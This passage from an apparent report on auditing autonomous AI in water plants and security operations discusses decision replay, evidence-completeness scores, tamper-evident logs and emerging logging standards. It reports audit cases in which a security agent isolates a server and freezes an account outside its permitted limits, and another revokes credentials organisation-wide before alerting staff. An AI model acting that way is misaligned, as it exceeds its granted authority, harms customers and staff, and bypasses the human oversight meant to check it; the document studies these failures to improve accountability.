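| Was the chlorine reading true? | No | No |
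| Was 0.98 a sensible threshold? | No | No |

Replay has an advantage in the third row because the auditor can replace the chlorine reading of 0.2 mg/l with the usual 0.5 and run the detector again. If the score falls to 0.60, the low reading was necessary for the shutdown request. A company can therefore produce explanations later by replaying decisions, but it cannot replay a decision if it kept only the explanation.

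Auditability does not require explainability. To judge whether a shutdown was reasonable, an auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as maintenance records, acceptance test results and the costs used to set the threshold. An explanation can help the auditor decide which of these to examine first.

### Auditing a false isolation

In SecODD, the framework for limiting what security software may do alone, Kang and colleagues audit an invented case. An autonomous agent sees a program renaming large numbers of files on a critical server, a possible sign of ransomware. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends its sessions and freezes its service account. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and isolating the server disrupts a service that customers use.

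The audit has five steps:

1. **Establish the control state.** Kang and colleagues treat the agent as being in the reversible automated state.
2. **Compare the action with the permitted limits.** The company had not entered the migration window into the software's limits. The action falls outside them, and this check fails.
3. **Review the evidence for each party.** The auditor compares each party's authority and duties with the records it kept.
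4. **Check the conditions for due care.** These include logging, human override and rehearsed recovery. Enough evidence was available, people could override the agent quickly enough and the company had rehearsed the reversal, so these checks pass.
5. **Correct the system.** The agent may only propose actions when information about planned changes is missing. It needs two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a server, and loses its authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical equipment.

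Three parties share responsibility. The company failed to pass on the migration schedule, the vendor had not dealt with the detector's sensitivity to changes in its data feeds, and the infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, fell short in providing logs usable as evidence.

SecODD also gives the company's share a score:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + β × (1 − probability of a timely override) + γ × (1 if a due-care condition failed)

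The company or its sector sets the weights. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an override probability of 0.9, this case scores 0.5 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.53. The score is meant for organising the inquiry, not for calculating damages, and it doesn't measure the vendor's or provider's share.

The first step is open to challenge. Elsewhere in the paper, Kang and colleagues use freezing a service account on a critical system as their example of a high-impact action. High-impact actions require advance authorisation, and the paper's test of human oversight also requires a record that two people approved. If the company had no advance authorisation, a due-care condition fails and the score rises to 0.73. An auditor should therefore classify each of the three actions separately, because a network cut may be easy to reverse, while a frozen account stops other services.

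The passing result for human oversight is based on how quickly staff usually respond, so it doesn't show that anyone looked at this isolation before customers lost service.

Kang and colleagues' second case has a clearer oversight failure. After maintenance, a clock runs wrong, and employees' time-based login codes stop working. An agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. This action is outside the agent's limits, and it alerts staff only afterwards. As a result of the audit, the agent's high-impact authority is suspended, and it may no longer revoke credentials organisation-wide on its own. If a clock fault were suspected in future, the agent would have to propose actions or halt, with milder measures available, such as slowing login attempts.

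### Why 95 per cent of the evidence may not be enough

The file-migration case passes on evidence even though the infrastructure provider's log delivery is at fault. SecODD's measure allows this:

Evidence completeness = required items available ÷ all required items

The default pass mark is 0.95, which companies can change. At that mark, a record with 19 of 20 items passes, whichever item is missing. Losing one of several duplicate temperature readings hardly affects the audit, but without the model version the auditor cannot replay the decision or tell whether a recent update caused the mistake, and so can only guess how to divide blame between the company and the vendor.

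The result also depends on how the company divides the record into items. With ten broad items, a record missing one scores 0.90 and fails. If the company splits one of those items, the raw inputs, into 191, the total rises to 200. A record could then lack all nine other items, including versions, commands and approvals, and still pass with 0.955.

Even a small chance of missing each item leaves many incident records incomplete. If each of 20 items has a 2 per cent chance of being missing, independently of the others, about 94 per cent of records contain at least 19 of the items and so reach the 0.95 mark, but only 67 per cent are complete.

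A better test requires all inputs, versions, commands, approvals and timestamps to be present, and can score the rest of the record as a percentage. The auditor should also report which question each gap leaves unanswered. For example, telling a regulator that the record doesn't establish which model was running is more useful than giving a score of 0.95.

### Where record-keeping breaks down

A vendor may refuse to hand over its model because it is a trade secret. The vendor can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the exact model without revealing it, and disclose the model later to a court or auditor. Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed model produced a committed result from committed inputs without revealing any of the three. They warn that such methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a large detector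 may be one of them. A commitment alone does not stop the vendor from destroying the model or refusing to disclose it. More simply, the vendor can deposit every version with a third party, where the auditor can replay the decision under a confidentiality agreement.

A water company can keep the inputs, outputs and handoffs behind a shutdown without the vendor's help. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) notes that a bank can do the same for a credit decision without the AI provider's cooperation.

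The provider of a cloud model may change or withdraw it, so the company should store the full prompt, the response and any version identifier. It can also send the model the same 50 test alerts every day, so that a sudden change in the answers helps to date an unannounced update. If the provider keeps copies of the exchanges, they can serve as a second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and the copies matched the researchers' own record exactly. A detector that keeps learning in use may change after every reading, so the company has to save its state at each alarm or switch off continuous learning.

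Storage is most limited on the controllers, which may have too little memory for long logs, but a separate computer can collect the data. One eight-byte reading a second from each of 51 sensors and actuators takes about 35 megabytes a day, or 13 gigabytes a year, so the company can easily keep all the readings. Network traffic averaging 10 megabits a second takes 108 gigabytes a day. The company could keep 30 days of traffic, about 3.2 terabytes, and save the hours around each alarm permanently. Reconstructing a slow attack would require keeping traffic for longer. In one set of Dai's tests, the second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough.

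The same records would be valuable to an intruder, because they contain network addresses, commands and alarm thresholds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that is encrypted by default and lets the company disclose single events to an auditor. Mandato stores only a hash of each sensitive value, and the company can reveal the value later. A plain hash doesn't protect the value recorded for an on/off valve, because an intruder can hash "open" and "closed" and compare the results with the stored hash. The software should add a secret random number to the value before hashing it.

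Deleting old data doesn't have to break the hash chain. In aiAuthZ, each entry's hash covers a digest of the sensitive data rather than the encrypted data itself, so the company can erase the data and still prove that the entry is unchanged. But it can't replay the decision after erasing the inputs, so it should keep them until the legal retention period and the period when claims are likely have both passed.

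An explanation recomputed for the audit can also mislead. Suppose the operator's screen ranked chlorine first and the laptop last. Nine months later, an explanation recomputed with the retrained detector and a new sampling run ranks the laptop first. An auditor who sees only the new list could conclude that the operator ignored the most suspicious item. The company should store the text and layout the operator saw, and label any later explanation with its date, model version and settings.

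### Technical standards for AI logs

No finished technical standard yet specifies what such a record must contain. The most general candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), which reached the final-draft stage in August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, describes its scope on the project page *Artificial intelligence* as common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the planned European standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

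An Internet Engineering Task Force draft on the identity and permissions of AI agents requires tamper-evident records and distinguishes a click in the agent's own window from a real authorisation. But Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient of an email. A plant using only those fields could record "stop" without naming the pump. A NIST draft covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for a company's approval rules or shutdown policy.

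*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an older NIST principle that a security-relevant action should be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". The paper distinguishes tracing an action from deciding whether it was justified, which requires more than the records used to trace it.

While the standards remain unfinished, a company can test its records by staging a shutdown. It gives the files to an engineer who was not on shift and asks for the sequence of events, the model version and the name of the person who approved the shutdown. It then repeats the exercise with one log removed and one entry altered. The engineer should be able to find the alteration and identify which questions can't be answered without the missing log. If the engineer has to ask the vendor which model was running, the company should fix its records before it lets the software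 request a real shutdown.
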